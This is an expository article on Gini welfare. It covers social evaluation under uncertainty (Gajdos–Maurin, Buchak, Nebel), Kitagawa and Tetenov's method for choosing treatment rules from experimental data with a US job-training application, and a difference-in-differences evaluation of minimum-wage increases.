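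Gajdos and Maurin argue from five axioms for a compromise between the ex ante and ex post scores. First, society can rank all policies, and does so continuously. Second, higher incomes for everyone in every state are an improvement. Third, multiplying all incomes by the same number changes no rankings. Fourth, if everyone faces the same proportional shocks to fixed base incomes, a better pattern of shocks makes society better off. Fifth, a policy ranks higher if it gives each person at least as good a prospect and produces at least as good a distribution in every state, with an improvement somewhere. They prove from these axioms that welfare must be strictly between the two scores whenever they differ.

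The axioms allow the weight α to vary from policy to policy, though a constant α is simpler. *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations* (Chew and Sagi, 2012) combines a generalized Gini score of people's average outcomes with a quadratic term for how their outcomes are correlated. This measure can also rank a shared fate above a fair coin and a fair coin above a fixed winner.

Combining the scores keeps the problems of both approaches. For any α above 0, a toss between (0, 10) and (10, 0) beats a certain (t, 10) if t is positive but small enough, even though the certain policy gives a better distribution in each state. For any α below 1, giving both people slightly less than 5 for certain beats the toss, although each person's expected outcome is higher under the toss. The final axiom in Gajdos and Maurin's list forbids neither choice, since it applies only when the same policy is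 better in both individual prospects and final distributions.

### One person's gambles

A gamble has a distribution function, so we can also use the Gini formula to value a single person's gambles. Yaari's dual theory of 1987 transforms probabilities instead of payoffs. It values a gamble by the same integral of f(1 − F(x)) that gives rank-dependent welfare, where 1 − F(x) is now the chance of winning more than x. If f(q) = q², a gamble is worth its mean payoff minus half the mean difference, which equals the expected lower payoff from two independent plays.

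Yaari's dual axiom applies to mixtures of payoffs, whereas the independence axiom applies to mixtures of probabilities (Experimental Economics Center, 2006). Like comonotone additivity for incomes, the dual axiom requires the ranking of two gambles to stay the same when each is averaged with a third, pairing payoffs in order from worst to best. *Dual Theory of Choice with Multivariate Risks* (Galichon and Henry, 2021) extends Yaari's theory to gambles over several goods.

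An even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $25 under the Gini formula, and also under expected utility with u(x) = √x. If the person has another $1,000, the gamble is still worth $25 under the Gini formula, but its value under the square-root utility rises to $49.40 because the stakes are now small relative to wealth. Under the Gini formula, the ranking of gambles stays the same when every payoff is increased by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. Economists call this constant risk aversion. Safra and Segal (1997) study its connection with the dual theory in *Constant Risk Aversion, The Dual Theory, and the Gini Inequality Index*.

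The Gini formula leads to several unusual choices. A person who uses it accepts a 50-50 bet only if the possible gain is more than three times the possible loss, whether the stakes are cents or thousands of dollars. They would pay up to $199 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $10,000, even though the expected loss is $100. They put either all their money or none of it into a risky asset, because doubling the investment doubles its value to them.

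They would also refuse an even bet to win $2.90 or lose $1, but would accept a package of a hundred independent bets like it, which has a Gini value of about $84. Their answer depends on whether they consider each bet alone or together with the rest of their life. For small bets, most people would find it unreasonable to keep refusing such favourable odds.

The formula's best-known departure from expected utility follows an example by the French economist Maurice Allais. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The Gini value of the gamble is 0.99² + 1.5 × 0.1² = 0.9951 million, so the certain million is better. The second choice replaces the 89% chance of $1 million with nothing in both options. This leaves an 11% chance of $1 million, with a Gini value of $12,100, or a 10% chance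 of $2.5 million, with a value of $25,000, so the ranking reverses. Expected utility rules out this reversal because both options lose the same 89% chance of $1 million.

### From gambles to societies

In the veil of ignorance thought experiment, someone chooses between societies without knowing who they will be, so their attitude to risk shapes their judgement about distribution. In Harsanyi's version, this person has an equal chance of being anyone and maximizes expected utility, so the best society is the one with the highest average utility. Rawls denied that people behind the veil can assign probabilities and had them choose the society whose worst-off members do best.

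Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues for a position between these two. Her argument has five premises:

1. The better of two distributions is the one that a rational person would choose behind the veil.
2. This person assigns an equal chance to being each member of society.
3. They can compare everyone's well-being on a single numerical scale.
4. A rational person may weight the outcomes of a gamble by rank.
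5. The person behind the veil must use the most cautious of the reasonable attitudes to risk, and this attitude gives better outcomes less weight than worse ones, but still some.

If a cautious chooser has an equal chance of ending up in any position in society, the probability of being in the best-off tenth is one tenth. A benefit for a tenth of the people therefore gets the same weight that the chooser gives to a one-in-ten chance of that benefit. So the best society is the one with the highest rank-weighted welfare.

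Buchak illustrates rank-weighting with someone deciding whether to leave a dull job, worth 4 units of utility, for a start-up. The start-up offers 1 unit with probability 0.2, 4 with probability 0.5, 6 with probability 0.29 and 7 with probability 0.01. Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximizer would take it. A more cautious person might square the probability of each additional benefit, which is the Gini weighting:

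$$1 + 0.8^2 \times 3 + 0.3^2 \times 2 + 0.01^2 \times 1 = 3.1001$$

This person stays in the dull job. Buchak considers both choices rational. On her view, utilities and probabilities don't determine how much the chance of a better result in one state should compensate for a worse result in another.

The premise about caution is based on how people take risks for others. Suppose an acquaintance hurts his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle a little. Someone could reasonably choose heat for themselves, but Buchak thinks they should choose ice for the acquaintance if they don't know his attitude to risk. Knowing that most people would take the risk would not justify heat if a sizable minority would refuse it. By contrast,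 the majority's taste is a good guide when choosing an ice cream flavour for someone.

Rank-weighted welfare follows from these premises when each society's outcomes are certain. Gini welfare follows only if squaring is the most cautious reasonable attitude, and Buchak uses squaring only as an example. In the extended Gini family, B ranks above A once the exponent exceeds 2.24, which corresponds to refusing fifty-fifty bets unless the possible gain is about 3.7 times the possible loss. If such caution is reasonable, a person behind the veil should choose B. Buchak's weights also apply to well-being rather than income, and if well-being is the square root of income, even the Gini weights favour B.

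The premises are controversial. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman argues that the assumption of equal chances and another hypothesis Buchak relies on are untenable. He concludes that her theory fails for the question of distribution that Rawls was asking. John Quiggin considered rank-weighting behind the veil in 1993 and saw no reason why the weights people use for gambles should also apply to social choices. Buchak replies that Quiggin's weights represented mistaken beliefs about probabilities, whereas hers represent a rational, defensible attitude.

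### Harsanyi's case for expected utility

Harsanyi's argument relies on expected utility and Buchak's on rank-weighting, so the main dispute is over the independence axiom for gambles. Epstein and Segal observe that the axiom is appealing because a coin can't land on both sides. If two gambles give the same prize on heads, it is hard to see why that prize should affect which gamble is better on tails. Someone who rejects the axiom must accept that changing the shared prize can reverse which gamble is better, as in the Allais pattern.

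Harsanyi's observer maximizes expected utility but can still be averse to income inequality. If everyone's utility is the logarithm of income, for example, the observer chooses B over A. But the observer doesn't care about inequality in utility itself, or about whether a loss and a gain fall to the same person or to different people.

His 1955 theorem reaches a similar conclusion without a veil. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (Nebel 2020) gives an example with two policies. One gives Ann and Bob 3 units of utility each, and the other tosses a fair coin to choose between (8, 0) and (0, 8). Both people prefer the toss, because it gives each of them an expected utility of 4. But Gini welfare is 2 however the coin lands, compared with 3 under the equal policy. Anyone who uses Gini welfare must therefore either override the preference both people share or reject the judgement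 that a policy is better if it is certain to produce a better distribution.

The theorem has limits. Sen questioned whether a weighted sum of the utilities that represent choices between gambles amounts to utilitarianism, since these utilities may not measure well-being. Mongin and Pivato (2018) emphasize that neither of Harsanyi's arguments extends well to Leonard Savage's theory of decisions, in which people have their own subjective probabilities. This seriously restricts how these arguments apply to real policies, because people disagree about what the policies will do.

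### Nebel's reply to Buchak

If Ann and Bob each use the rank-based Gini weights for risk, the toss is worth only 2 to each, and both prefer the equal policy, so the conflict disappears in their case. Nebel shows that it still arises in other cases, even when everyone has this same attitude to risk.

The examples involve two people, Cat and Dan, and two equally likely states. Individuals and society all give the worse result a weight of 3/4 and the better one 1/4. The ex post score applies these weights first across people and then across states, while the ex ante score uses the opposite order. Earlier, both scores used plain averages over states. The veiled score treats the four combinations of person and state as the possible results of one gamble, with weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16 from worst to best.

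| Cat and Dan in state 1 | Cat and Dan in state 2 | Gini welfare in each state | Value to Cat and to Dan | Ex post | Ex ante | Veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (32, 32) | (56, 24) | 32, 32 | 38, 26 | 32 | 29 | 30 |
| (32, 28) | (60, 32) | 29, 39 | 39, 29 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 32 |
| (24, 32) | (56, 32) | 26, 38 | 32, 32 | 29 | 32 | 30 |
| (52, 24) | (24, 52) | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

Ex post, the policy in the top row beats the one below it, although Cat and Dan would both prefer the lower one. Ex ante, a policy that gives (24, 32) in one state and (56, 32) in the other beats one that gives (32, 28) and (60, 32), although the first policy's distribution is worse in each state. Nebel adds that someone using the ex ante score would avoid learning the state before choosing, even for free, because they know that learning it would change their choice.

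Nebel argues that a person behind the veil would use the veiled score, because they don't know who they are or which state will occur and have no reason to resolve one uncertainty before the other. But this score ranks the bottom row above the top row, even though the top row has a better distribution in both states. It also ranks the bottom row above the third, even though Cat and Dan both prefer the third.

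A further example shows that no other way of extending Gini welfare to uncertain policies can avoid the problem. It uses the failure of separability, since people whom a choice doesn't affect can reverse the Gini ranking of the options. Take four people and two equally likely states:

| | State 1 | Gini welfare | State 2 | Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | (32, 32, 32, 32) | 32 | (16, 64, 80, 80) | 47 |
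| Second policy | (16, 64, 32, 32) | 27 | (32, 32, 80, 80) | 44 |

The first policy gives a better distribution in both states, yet each person has the same chances under both policies. The first person has an even chance of 16 or 32, the second of 32 or 64, and the others of 32 or 80. Now suppose everyone gets one more unit under the second policy. All four people then strictly prefer it, whatever their attitude to risk, but its Gini welfare is still lower in each state, at 28 and 45. Any ranking of uncertain policies must either go against everyone's preferences here or favor a policy whose distribution is sure to be worse.

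Buchak considers only societies whose outcomes are certain, so Nebel's examples don't contradict her conclusion about distributions, but they weaken the case for using the veil to reach it. She wants to justify society's choice to each person, which makes it awkward to override a preference everyone shares. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself, even when it is bad for nobody, can more easily justify overriding such preferences and using ex post Gini welfare. But they must then defend the rank weights directly as a view about inequality, because they can no longer appeal to what a cautious individual would choose for themselves.

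## Choosing who receives a treatment

Many policies change a distribution by deciding who receives a treatment. A government with a job-training programme can offer it to everyone, only to people with low past earnings, or only to people who left school early. Each treatment rule leads to a different distribution of incomes, and Gini welfare can rank these distributions. But the government has not observed them, and at best has data from an experiment that offered training to some people at random.

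Kitagawa and Tetenov published a method in 2021 for choosing a rule from such data. It is meant for a government that cannot redistribute income afterwards. A government that could tax and transfer at no cost should pick the rule with the highest mean income and then share out the gains. Otherwise, it has to consider inequality when it chooses the rule.

In principle, the government can maximize mean income simply by treating each group of people with the same observed characteristics whenever treatment raises that group's average. But Gini welfare depends on the whole distribution of outcomes in each group, with and without treatment, and on how the groups' distributions combine. The best rule for Gini welfare seems to have no simple formula, even if the government knows all these distributions.

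### From an experiment to an estimate of welfare

Take a rule G that treats some groups and not others. A participant in the experiment provides direct evidence about G only if they happened to get what G would have given them. The method keeps these participants, drops the rest, and gives more weight to those whose assignment was less likely. If e(X) is the probability that the experiment treated someone with characteristics X, the weight of participant i is

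$$\omega_i(G) = \begin{cases} 1/e(X_i) & \text{if } G \text{ treats } i \text{ and the experiment did too} \\ 1/(1 - e(X_i)) & \text{if neither treats } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the experiment treated two thirds of participants, each treated person whom G would also treat counts as 1.5 people, and each untreated person whom G would also leave out counts as 3. The estimated share of people at or below outcome y under G is then

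$$\hat F_G(y) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i(G)\,\mathbf{1}\{Y_i > y\}$$

where Yᵢ is the participant's outcome and the last factor is 1 if Yᵢ exceeds y and 0 if not. Putting this into the integral formula for Gini welfare gives

$$\hat W(G) = \int_0^\infty (1 - \hat F_G(y))^2\,dy = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\omega_i(G)\,\omega_j(G)\,\min(Y_i, Y_j)$$

The double sum is the average smaller outcome of two random draws, with the new weights. The last step is to find the rule with the highest estimate. (In a given sample the weights may add up to slightly more or less than n. Kitagawa and Tetenov correct for negative values of the estimated F, and also analyse a version that rescales the weights.)

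Suppose an experiment has six participants with the same observed characteristics, three of whom are treated. The treated participants end up with 10, 52 and 58, and the others with 20, 30 and 70. Each person has a weight of 2 under the rule that matches their assignment, so the estimated distribution is A if everyone is treated and B if nobody is. The mean is the same in both cases. Gini welfare is higher if everyone is treated, but extended Gini welfare with ν = 3 is higher if nobody is.

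The search has to be limited to reasonably simple rules. Without a limit, the best-scoring rule would treat exactly those combinations of characteristics whose treated participants happened to do well, and it would perform badly on new people. Governments also have legal and political reasons to restrict which characteristics a rule may use.

### How much welfare the chosen rule can lose

Regret is the Gini welfare of the best rule in the class minus the welfare of the rule chosen from the data, averaged over all the samples the experiment might have drawn. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests thinking of it as compensation. If a government had to compensate everyone it wrongly treated or wrongly left out for their losses, worst-case regret would be the most it could have to pay.

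Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the sample size. For the extended Gini family, their bound is

$$\text{regret} \le C\,\frac{\nu\,\Upsilon}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}$$

where C is a fixed constant and the other symbols reflect the assumptions:

- κ is the lowest probability with which the experiment gave anyone either treatment or no treatment. It must be positive, and among people with the same characteristics, assignment must be unrelated to how they would fare.
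- Υ limits how heavy the upper tail of outcomes can be. Slightly more than a finite variance is enough. A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5 fails this condition, although its Gini welfare is finite.
- v measures the complexity of the class of rules. It is the largest number of people for whom some rule in the class can pick out every possible subset. For rules that draw a straight line through a chart of two characteristics, v is 3.

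The bound is proportional to ν, so it is twice as large for Gini welfare (ν = 2) as for the mean (ν = 1). Both bounds shrink at the same rate, and halving either takes four times as many participants. Kitagawa and Tetenov also show that no method of choosing a non-randomized rule from the data can guarantee a faster rate without further assumptions. The theorem excludes criteria that depend only on the worst-off person.

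If researchers have to estimate the assignment probabilities from observational data, the bound can shrink more slowly as the sample grows. With two characteristics and probabilities that vary only moderately smoothly with them, halving the bound can take eight times as much data.

Opocher stresses that such a guarantee applies to the procedure, not to any particular recommendation. A government with a single unlucky sample may do much worse than the average. But the populations that produce the worst case are often implausible, so typical losses may be far below the bound.

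The method also assumes that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else's outcome. This is questionable for job training, since trained people may take jobs that others would have got. An experiment with a few thousand participants spread over many local labour markets could miss this effect, which would matter more if the government trained everyone eligible.

### Groups, costs and the population that counts

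A government that maximizes mean income can decide about each group separately. If it maximizes Gini welfare instead, the best choice for one group can depend on what another group receives. In an example with two equally large groups, everyone in the first has an income of 4 without treatment, but with treatment half have 2 and half have 9. Everyone in the second has 1 without treatment and 20 with it.

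| Who gets the treatment | Mean | Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| First group only | 3.25 | 1.69 |
| Second group only | 12 | 8 |
| Both groups | 12.75 | 8.69 |

Treating the first group lowers Gini welfare if the second group is untreated and raises it if the second group is treated. A richer group can cause this kind of reversal, and here the government's policy creates that group. If an agency tested the treatment on the first group before treating the second, it would wrongly conclude that the first group should never be treated.

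Who pays for the treatment also matters, because Gini welfare depends on the payers' income ranks, while the mean depends only on the total cost. Suppose society starts at B = (20, 30, 70) and can treat one person at a cost of 6. Treating the poorest person would raise their income by 5, and treating the richest would raise theirs by 7.

| | Mean after cost | Gini welfare if the recipient pays | Gini welfare if everyone pays 2 |
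|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 40 | 28.89 | 28.89 |
| Treat the poorest | 39.67 | 28.33 | 29.67 |
| Treat the richest | 40.33 | 29.00 | 27.67 |

Treating the poorest person improves Gini welfare only if everyone shares the cost, and treating the richest improves it only if the richest person pays. Kitagawa and Tetenov point out that the allocation of costs can therefore be another policy tool. It can also make a treatment look good when giving cash would be better. If the government can collect 2 from everyone, it could give the poorest person 6 in cash instead of a treatment worth 5, which would raise Gini welfare to 30.22.

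A third choice is the population over which to measure inequality. People eligible for a programme usually make up a small part of a country, and counting everyone else can change which rule is best. The method can include everyone else by combining the estimated distribution for eligible people with the known distribution for the rest, weighted by population. This assumes that the programme leaves the incomes of ineligible people unchanged.

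### Why treating people at random does not help

A rule could also treat a random share of the people in a group. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that this is never necessary, because for any randomized rule, some non-randomized rule gives Gini welfare at least as high.

Suppose a randomized rule treats a share δ(x) of the people with characteristics x. For any number u between 0 and 1, let G(u) be the non-randomized rule that treats everyone whose δ(x) is at least u. A group with δ(x) = 0.3 gets the treatment under G(u) for all values of u up to 0.3, which is 30% of them. The distribution under the randomized rule is therefore the average of the distributions under the rules G(u):

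$$F_\delta(y) = \int_0^1 F_{G(u)}(y)\,du$$

The function (1 − F)² is convex in F, so its value at an average is no higher than the average of its values. Applying this at every y and integrating gives

$$W(F_\delta) \le \int_0^1 W(F_{G(u)})\,du$$

At least one of the rules G(u) must do as well as their average, so it does at least as well as the randomized rule.

In the example with six participants, treating everyone leads to A, with a Gini welfare of 29.33, and treating nobody leads to B, with 28.89. Treating a random half leads to (10, 20, 30, 52, 58, 70), whose Gini welfare of 27.89 is lower than both because Gini welfare penalizes combining different distributions.

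*Treatment recommendation with distributional targets* (2020) uses a related property, quasi-convexity, to choose among several treatments. Under quasi-convexity, a mixture never scores higher than its best component, so a search for the highest Gini welfare can ignore mixtures when every pure treatment is available.

The theorem depends on the criterion, which evaluates only the final distribution and not whether people had equal chances. Someone who thinks a lottery is fairer than excluding a whole group will therefore not find the theorem persuasive. Other criteria can favour mixing. In *Leave No One Undermined* (2025), the planner cares about how unequally people lose from getting the wrong treatment. When a treatment helps some people and harms others whom the rule cannot tell apart, that planner often prefers to treat only a fraction of them.

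When capacity is limited, a lottery can do better than every feasible non-randomized rule, even under Gini welfare. Suppose everyone looks alike and has 10, the treatment would give each of them 20, and only half can be treated. The only feasible non-randomized rule is then to treat nobody, which gives a Gini welfare of 10, while treating a random half gives 12.5. The proof fails here because a rule G(u) that does at least as well as the lottery may need more places than there are. For this case, Kitagawa and Tetenov use a rule to define who is eligible, then assign places at random among those people if too many qualify.

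### When a wider spread is better

If treated outcomes first-order dominate untreated outcomes in every group, Gini welfare and mean income both favour treating everyone, because treating another group never raises the cumulative distribution function F at any outcome level, whatever the other groups receive. The two criteria can disagree only when the treatment lowers some quantile of a group's outcomes.

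Kitagawa and Tetenov illustrate such disagreements with log-normal distributions, which are a common model of incomes. The logarithm of a log-normal outcome is normally distributed, with a mean m and a standard deviation σ. Gini welfare is then

$$W = 2\,e^{\,m + \sigma^2/2}\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right]$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With m = 0, the median is always 1, and a higher σ spreads outcomes out on both sides of it.

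| σ | Mean | Gini coefficient | Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.03 | 0.140 | 0.887 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.329 | 0.804 |
| 0.8 | 1.38 | 0.428 | 0.787 |
| 0.87 | 1.46 | 0.462 | 0.786 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.520 | 0.791 |
| 1.5 | 3.08 | 0.711 | 0.890 |

The mean rises with σ throughout, because the top incomes grow faster than the bottom ones shrink. Gini welfare falls until σ reaches about 0.87 and then rises.

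Suppose two equally large groups both have σ = 0.8 without treatment. If the treatment reduces σ to 0.6 in both, treating everyone maximises Gini welfare and treating nobody maximises mean income. If it raises σ to 0.9, the reverse is true, although treating everyone lowers Gini welfare by less than 0.001. If it raises σ to 1.5, treating everyone maximises both.

The treatment may also affect the two groups differently. If the goal is to maximise mean income, the decision to treat a group depends only on whether treatment raises that group's σ. Under Gini welfare, the best rule can switch directly from treating only the first group to treating only the second as the effects vary. Near such a switch, a small error in estimating the effects could lead to treating only the wrong group.

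The rise in Gini welfare at high σ will trouble anyone concerned mainly with poverty. Gini welfare is slightly higher at σ = 1.5 than at σ = 0.25, even though the person at the tenth percentile has only 0.15 at σ = 1.5, compared with 0.73 at σ = 0.25. Enough extra income further up the distribution can outweigh a large loss near the bottom in Gini welfare, just as it can in the mean.

### Job training in the United States

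Kitagawa and Tetenov applied their method to data from the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, an American experiment. Their sample contains 9,223 adults, and the experiment gave a random two thirds of them access to training, job-search assistance and other services for 18 months. The outcome is total earnings over the 30 months after assignment. The rules use only years of education and earnings in the year before the programme. They leave out race, sex and age, which would often be illegal or unacceptable grounds for deciding who gets training.

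A threshold rule sets a cutoff for education, a cutoff for past earnings, or both. A linear rule compares a weighted sum of education and past earnings with a single cutoff.

| Rule | Share treated | Mean | Gini welfare | Extended Gini, ν = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0% | $15,311 | $6,769 | $1,561 |
| Treat everyone | 100% | $16,487 | $7,423 | $1,786 |
| Threshold rule with highest mean | 95% | $16,646 | $7,490 | $1,807 |
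| Threshold rule with highest Gini welfare | 80% | $16,462 | $7,522 | $1,828 |
| Threshold rule with highest score for ν = 5 | 52% | $16,153 | $7,388 | $1,835 |
| Linear rule with highest mean | 96% | $16,670 | $7,528 | $1,820 |
| Linear rule with highest Gini welfare | 78% | $16,489 | $7,537 | $1,839 |
| Linear rule with highest score for ν = 5 | 51% | $16,154 | $7,405 | $1,852 |

Choosing the threshold rule with the highest Gini welfare instead of the one with the highest mean earnings raises Gini welfare by $32 (0.4%), or about one dollar a month, and lowers mean earnings by $184 (1.1%). By comparison, treating everyone instead of nobody raises Gini welfare by $654.

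The type of rule matters about as much as the criterion. The linear rule with the highest mean earnings has a Gini welfare of $7,528, slightly more than any threshold rule achieves, including the one chosen to maximize Gini welfare.

As ν rises, the best rules treat fewer people and concentrate on those with the lowest past earnings. The threshold rule for ν = 5 treats only 52%, and its Gini welfare is $35 lower than if everyone were treated. The best rule changes in jumps. For example, the linear rule with the highest mean is still the best at ν = 1.75, and the linear rule for ν = 5 is also the best at ν = 8.

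Compared with the threshold rule that maximizes the mean, the Gini rule produces higher earnings between about the 40th and 80th percentiles and lower earnings above that, so its gains don't go to the very poorest. Someone concerned mainly with the poorest fifth would need a different criterion, such as the average outcome of a worst-off fraction, which *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) uses.

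These figures are point estimates without standard errors, and the same data were used to select and score the rules, which inflates each rule's score on its own criterion. A rough calculation suggests that the differences are hard to distinguish from chance. The two threshold rules disagree about at least 15% of the sample, or nearly 1,400 people, of whom about 460 were in the control group. Using a slightly larger sample from the same study, Ai, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare*, report a standard deviation of earnings of about $16,800. An estimate of the average effect on 1,400 people would then have a standard error of about $960, or $140 when averaged over the whole sample, so the $184 difference in mean earnings is not much larger than its standard error. The difference in Gini welfare has a smaller standard error, because high earnings count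 for less, but it would have to be below about $16 for a gain of $32 to stand out clearly, which seems unlikely.

The comparison also leaves out the cost of the programme. The Gini rule treats 80% of people instead of 95%, so if the programme costs more than about $1,230 per person treated, the Gini rule has the higher mean after costs as well. A government that included costs from the start would probably choose different rules under both criteria.

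Kitagawa and Tetenov measured inequality only among the people in the study, who were economically disadvantaged. They note that a government is more likely to care about inequality in the whole population. Measuring it there could easily reverse the choice of rule. The Gini rule lowers mean income by $184 and the mean difference by $432, so it is better than the income-maximizing rule only when the dispersion weight is above 0.426. If everyone outside the programme is richer than everyone in it, the weight for a group that makes up a share a of the population is a/(4 − 2a), which exceeds 0.426 only if a is above 92%. The exact threshold would differ in practice because some people outside the programme are poorer than some participants, but eligible adults make up far less than 92% of Americans.

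Taking inequality into account can also mean treating more people. *Locally Robust Policy Learning* (2025) extends the approach to observational data and reports an application in which the rule that maximizes Gini welfare treats 87% of people, compared with 84% for the rule that maximizes the mean. Switching from the mean rule to the Gini rule lowers the mean outcome from 39,727 to 39,383 and the Gini coefficient from 0.392 to 0.386. The gain in Gini welfare is again tiny, at most about 30 after allowing for rounding.

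### Finding the best rule

A computer can try every possible cutoff when the rule uses one or two characteristics, but with many characteristics the search becomes much harder for Gini welfare than for the mean. Each participant's contribution to the estimated mean depends only on their own treatment. The estimate of Gini welfare has a term for every pair of participants, and that term counts only if the rule assigns both people the treatments they received in the experiment. With 9,223 participants, there are about 42.5 million pairs. Kitagawa and Tetenov left efficient computation as an open question.

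Fang, Liu and Pang (2024), in *Classification and Treatment Learning with Constraints via Composite Heaviside Optimization*, study the closely related problem of finding the rule with the highest mean income among those that keep the Gini coefficient below a cap. The Gini constraint contains the same products of pairs. Fang, Liu and Pang represent each yes-or-no condition by a 0–1 variable, which makes the problem an integer programme that standard software can in principle solve exactly.

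Large problems are hard for the software to solve, so Fang and colleagues solve a series of smaller ones. They start from a rule that meets the cap and look for the conditions that it only just satisfies or only just fails. The software may change these, while the others stay fixed. If the rule improves, the next round starts from the new rule with fewer conditions open to change. Otherwise, the next round opens more of them. The search stops after several of these expansions bring no improvement.

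They tested this on simulated data with four treatments and thirty characteristics. In the smallest problems, with 100 yes-or-no conditions, the standard approach was usually better and often took less than a second. With 500 conditions and a cap of 0.5, the standard approach failed to find any rule that met the cap within an hour in four of five datasets. The progressive method found one in all five, within about 35 minutes. With 1,500 conditions, the standard approach failed in all five datasets and the progressive method failed in one.

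A cap on inequality is a different objective from Gini welfare, because reducing inequality below the cap earns nothing and exceeding it is never allowed. In one simulated dataset, tightening the cap from 0.7 to 0.5 reduced the Gini coefficient from 0.58 to 0.50 but cut mean income from about 20.6 to 16.1. Gini welfare fell from about 8.7 to 8.0, so by that criterion the loss of income outweighed the reduction in inequality.

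Still, a method that handles caps can help maximize Gini welfare. The rule with the highest Gini welfare must have the highest mean among all rules whose Gini coefficient is no higher than its own, since any such rule with a higher mean would have higher Gini welfare. One could therefore solve the capped problem for a range of caps and pick the solution with the highest μ(1 − G). Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Constrained Affine Heaviside Composite Optimization Problems by a Progressive IP Approach*, extend the progressive method to problems that mix positive and negative terms, but test it on classification tasks, not on welfare.

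Ai and colleagues automate the choice of how complex the rule should be. They divide the data into parts, fit rules of increasing complexity on some parts and score them on the others. Their method covers a broad range of criteria, including the Gini coefficient, and estimates the assignment probabilities if researchers don't know them. They prove that expected regret comes close to the best available balance between the loss from using rules that are too simple and the loss from fitting complicated rules to limited data.

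Their application uses 11,008 people from the same job-training study but maximizes the mean divided by the standard deviation, not Gini welfare. The method selected the simplest of five classes of rules. The resulting rule lowers mean earnings by 0.42% and the standard deviation by 0.88% compared with a rule that maximizes the mean. This ratio can fall when only the richest person gains, so unlike Gini welfare, it doesn't always respect first-order dominance.

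Ai and colleagues describe the computation as a remaining challenge, because the search may settle on a rule that is better than similar rules but not the best overall. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove their bound on regret for the rule with the highest estimated welfare. If the search stops at a rule whose estimated welfare is $50 lower, the bound rises by $50, which is more than the estimated gain from using Gini welfare in the job-training study.

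## Evaluating policies with Gini welfare and with rival criteria

Once a policy is in force, an evaluator can observe the distribution it produced but has to infer what the distribution would have been without it. The policy's effect is the difference in Gini welfare between the two distributions. Comparing their means and Gini coefficients shows whether the effect came from a change in the mean, in inequality, or in both. An evaluator who applies other criteria to the same evidence may reach a different conclusion.

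### Splitting an effect into mean and inequality

Suppose a policy changes the mean from μ₀ to μ₁ and the Gini coefficient from G₀ to G₁. Dalia Ghanem, Désiré Kédagni and Ismael Mourifié, in *Evaluating the Impact of Regulatory Policies on Social Welfare in Difference-in-Difference Settings*, write the change in Gini welfare as

$$W_1 - W_0 = (\mu_1 - \mu_0)(1 - G_1) - \mu_0(G_1 - G_0)$$

The first term is the mean component and the second is the inequality component. In the earlier example, where the mean rises from 40 to 44 and the Gini coefficient from 0.25 to 0.30, the mean adds 2.8 and inequality subtracts 2.0. The earlier split gave 3 and 2.2 because it changed the mean first. The difference of 0.2 arises only when both change, and it can't be assigned to either component from data. The order doesn't affect the sign of either component, but an evaluator who reports their sizes should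 state which formula was used.

### A minimum-wage increase

Difference-in-differences is the usual way to estimate what would have happened without a policy. It assumes that the average outcome in the treated group would have changed by the same amount as in a comparison group. This assumption gives only the average outcome without the policy, and calculating a Gini coefficient requires the whole distribution.

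Ghanem and colleagues instead assume that, without the policy, the statistical dependence between wages and being in the treated group would have stayed the same. Suppose the 40th percentile wage in the comparison states was $11 before the policy and $12 after it. If 35% of people in the treated states earned $11 or less before the policy, the assumption implies that 35% would have earned $12 or less afterwards without it. Repeating this for every wage gives the whole missing distribution.

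Minimum wages complicate the matching because many workers earn exactly the minimum. These workers occupy many ranks but share one wage, so the data don't determine which of those ranks a later wage belongs to. The method then gives a range of possible distributions and a range of possible effects on welfare.

The application compares American hourly wages in 2010 and 2015, counting unemployed people's wages as zero. The treated states raised their minimum wage by at least 25 cents.

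| | Minimum below $8 in 2010 | Minimum of $8 or more in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wage in treated states, 2015 | $22.12 | $25.83 |
| Effect on the mean | −$1.49 to $0.06 | $0.12 to $0.56 |
| Gini welfare in treated states, 2015 | $14.53 | $16.89 |
| Effect on Gini welfare | −$0.21 to $0.08 | $0.06 to $0.36 |
| Effect on Gini welfare among the lowest-paid quarter | $0.12 to $0.38 | $0.24 to $0.51 |
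| Effect on Gini welfare among the lowest-paid tenth | $0.23 to $0.39 | $0.54 to $0.80 |

In the states that started with a higher minimum wage, Gini welfare rose by between 0.4% and 2.1% of its 2015 level. The mean component is positive, at $0.08 to $0.37, but the inequality component could be positive or negative. In the other states, the direction of the overall effect is unclear. The estimates suggest little or no loss of jobs paying under $11 in either group.

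The lowest-paid quarter gained in both groups of states. Where the minimum wage was already $8 or more, Gini welfare also rose among the lowest-paid 1%, 2.5%, 5% and half. If it rose for every other share, the new distribution would have third-degree upward dominance over the old one, and every rank-based criterion that gives priority to transfers lower in the distribution would rank the new distribution higher.

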